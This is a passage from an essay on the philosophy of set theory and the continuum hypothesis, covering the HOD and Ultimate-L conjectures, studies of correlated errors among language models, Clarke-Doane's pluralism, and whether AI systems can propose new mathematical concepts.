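If an AI system proved both the HOD Conjecture and the stronger Ultimate-L Conjecture, the implications for CH would depend on one's view of sets.

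A realist, who thinks that CH is simply true or false, would have better reason to believe that CH is true. Blue sets out the argument. Forcing connects V to a family of universes, and CH holds in only some of them. Toshimichi Usuba proved that, given strong enough large cardinals, forcing over one member of this family produces all the others. If Ultimate-L exists, it is that member, and CH is true there. On this argument, the failure of CH in other universes no longer matters, since they are all extensions of that one.

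The philosopher Shivaram Lingamneni objects that this changes the question from whether CH is true to whether it is true in one chosen universe. Lingamneni also thinks supporters prefer Ultimate-L because it answers so many questions, which is not evidence that the answers are right. Mathematicians who worked on the Riemann hypothesis always had to allow that it might be false, however inconvenient that would be. Blue replies that mathematicians test for truth by proof from accepted axioms, never by comparing a theorem with some model outside mathematics, and that the same test should apply to CH.

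This reply makes CH look more like an ordinary problem, but its solution then depends on which axioms mathematicians accept. Blue requires that a solution be formalisable in ZFC or a widely accepted extension of it, and V = Ultimate-L is not widely accepted.

A pluralist would instead learn from the same proofs that a universe with very large cardinals can also have the detailed structure that makes CH provable in it. That would be a major discovery about the range of possible universes, but the universes where CH is false would still exist, and the pluralist would not regard them as mistakes.

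Someone who agrees with Feferman that CH is indefinite would accept the proofs as well, because they are about which sentences follow from certain axioms. But the proofs would not make the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers any clearer. Feferman thought the chance of mathematicians in general accepting the assumptions behind this approach was "practically nil".

If set theorists instead came to trust a refutation of the HOD Conjecture, realists would lose the most developed argument for CH. They might become more sympathetic to forcing axioms, but those axioms would still need support of their own. Pluralists and followers of Feferman would have no more reason than before to expect a single answer.

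Lücke and Poveda still treated the HOD Conjecture as open in September 2026, and no AI system has settled it. It would be a natural target for one, since a positive answer needs only a proof.

### Would agreement among AI systems be evidence?

Suppose several companies built systems far better than people at set theory, and all the systems concluded that CH was false. Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same conclusion separately, but AI systems learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

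*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time in such cases, although neither company had announced a direct connection between the models. More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, so the errors of better models will not necessarily be more independent.

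*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On average, the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.77, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One can work out what this does to the value of a second opinion. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces the error as much as averaging

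n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent forecasters would. For three models and r = 0.77, this is 3/2.54, or about 1.2. For three people and r = 0.2, it is about 2.1. However many models with r = 0.77 one adds, the result never exceeds 1/0.77, or 1.3.

This probably exaggerates the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, all well-informed forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. The models in the study are also old. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern on 46 difficult science questions with known answers. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got six of the questions wrong, and when the two companies' models shared a wrong answer, they typically gave it consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample was too small to show that the models matched more often than chance would explain.

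*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models 42 forced-choice questions about subjects such as human nature, and the models agreed on around half. One position they shared was that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. No test could confirm this, and the models' agreement would be a poor reason to believe it.

No controlled study of models' opinions about CH seems to exist. The nearest thing is *AI Roundtable Debate*, a demonstration by the AI company Opper in which six models discussed whether CH has a determinate truth value. Five voted that it does not, and only Grok 4.20 voted that it does. The models could read each other's arguments before the final vote, and Sonar Pro then cited the "overwhelming consensus" of the first round in support of its position. Several models made the same argument, that plausible new axioms settle CH in different ways and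 set theorists have not converged on one. This argument is common in the literature, so the five votes are closer to one argument repeated than to separate judgments.

The discussion also left an error uncorrected, and none of the other models' final statements mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.7 argued that a theorem of Richard Dedekind's fixes the structure of the whole numbers, but that nothing comparable fixes which sets of whole numbers exist. Zermelo proved a comparable theorem for sets in 1930. Both theorems use second-order logic, which allows statements about all subsets of a domain, and CH is either true in every universe that satisfies Zermelo's axioms in this logic or false in all of them. The objection that this logic presupposes the idea of an arbitrary subset also applies to Dedekind's theorem, so the contrast needs more argument than the model gave.

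A better experiment would keep the systems apart, leave all work on new axioms out of their training text, and test whether they came to accept projective determinacy by themselves. If they did, that would suggest the reasons for determinacy do not depend on one community's habits. But the systems would still have learned from human mathematics what counts as a good explanation, and might have inherited a bias from it.

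If separately built systems converged on an answer to CH, it would be most useful to ask for their reasons. A new argument that set theorists could follow would deserve attention even if only one system had found it. Without such an argument, the systems' agreement would be hard to interpret, because nobody could check their earlier judgments about axioms against known answers.

### Clarke-Doane's pluralism

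This assumes that there is an answer to find. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that most questions about axioms have no such answer. On his view, mathematical objects exist independently of us, but there are so many kinds that people with different axioms can all be right about different objects. Sets satisfy the axiom of choice, and there are also "shmets", which are like sets except that the axiom fails for them. Asking whether the axiom is really true is then like asking whether the parallel postulate is really true, when it holds in some geometries and fails in others.

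The main argument for many universes of sets is that if there were only one, it would be hard to explain why our beliefs about it are reliable, since we cannot see sets or interact with them. Clarke-Doane argues that we could easily have ended up with different axioms, and that our beliefs would then have been systematically false. Hamkins's imaginary history, in which CH became an axiom, shows how this might have happened. If there are many universes, people in that history would have had true beliefs about a different one. The philosopher J. C. Beall compares this solution to making a target bigger when it is hard to hit.

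Arithmetic is an exception. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, imagines a computer that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Whether the computer would ever stop does not depend on which concepts we prefer. Without facts of this kind, there would be no fact about whether a scientific theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory predicts everything. So on this view, the Riemann hypothesis and the HOD Conjecture each have one correct answer, even though CH does not.

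In the case of CH, we still have to choose which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane says in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* that which concept we ought to use is the only question that is not about the meanings of words. We could use a stronger prover to find out what follows from each concept. Whether to use a concept in which CH holds would depend on our purposes, and people with different purposes could reasonably choose differently.

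### The contrast with ethics

Clarke-Doane thinks the same approach is much less satisfying in ethics. Suppose killing one person would save five, and there are several equally real kinds of obligation. According to one kind, we ought to kill the person, and according to another, we ought not to. Someone who knew all this would still have to decide what to do. In mathematics, one can believe that CH holds for one kind of set and fails for another, but nobody can both kill the person and not kill them.

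Clarke-Doane concludes that facts alone never settle what to do, not even facts about what we ought to do. This conclusion extends G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that someone could know everything else about an act and still wonder whether it was good.

One objection is that the contrast between mathematics and morality is false, because pluralism about sets also leaves open the practical question of which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane accepts this but replies that nobody expected mathematical facts to settle what we should do, whereas settling that is the whole point of moral facts. For CH, though, the objection matters more than the reply, because a community of mathematicians that has to choose one concept for its textbooks could know all the theorems about both and still not know which to choose.

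A realist can also deny that there are several kinds of obligation. The philosopher Sarah McGrath suggests that the concept of what we ought to do may have no rivals, just as some philosophers think that nothing could be almost the same as consciousness without being consciousness. McGrath adds that some facts seem to settle questions by themselves, as when knowing what will happen settles what to expect.

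Clarke-Doane answers that even if there were only one kind of obligation, we could still ask whether to let it guide us. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is in danger and that help is possible, but does not need to check that helping would be good. The step from what will happen to what one ought to expect is itself a step from facts to norms. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticises the way Clarke-Doane presents the challenge, but offers an improved version of it against an important form of moral realism.

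Realists about sets can similarly reply that one universe is privileged, perhaps because forcing over it produces all the others. Clarke-Doane considers the corresponding reply in ethics and asks why we should care about that kind of privilege and not some other. A set theorist who preferred the richest universe to the one that produces the others could ask the same question about CH.

### Asking questions and choosing concepts

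If settling CH is a matter of choosing a concept, a record of answering other people's questions is only indirect evidence of the ability required. Many mathematicians drew this distinction in 2026. After the October release, Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, expected machines to generate more of the proofs but thought the purpose of mathematics would still be to ask questions and understand.

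People who build or test the systems have said something similar. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Brown wrote that the model was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Epoch AI says on its FrontierMath: Open Problems page that even the most impressive AI contributions so far have applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory would be a significant further step.

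Some doubt that the distinction will last. Roman Sauer was stunned to find his favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities. Litt had said in January that models did not yet develop the "philosophies or analogies" that guide research, but wondered whether these were only a way of compressing many ideas into a form people can digest. If so, a machine could learn to produce them.

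Later events partly support both sides. Claude's decisive idea for the Riemann hypothesis was an analogy that specialists had missed, which is more than the routine use of a known method. But people posed the question, and Alpöge chose the direction. In the AlphaEvolve work on card orders, it was people who noticed the hidden cubes. None of the results described so far is a definition or conjecture that an AI system proposed and mathematicians then used as a starting point for their own work.

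AI may soon produce useful new concepts, and the lack of examples so far is weak evidence that it cannot. Companies have mostly tested their systems on questions people had already asked. It also takes years to see whether a new concept is useful, while a Lean proof can be checked in hours.

Conjectures would be a good test of the missing ability, because they can be partly checked. If an AI system proposed a hundred, mathematicians could later count how many turned out to be true and how many led to interesting work. A system with an excellent record would have shown judgment as well as skill at proof. Set theorists would then have a reason to take seriously an axiom it recommended. They would still need to examine its argument, since no later proof could show that it was right about CH.
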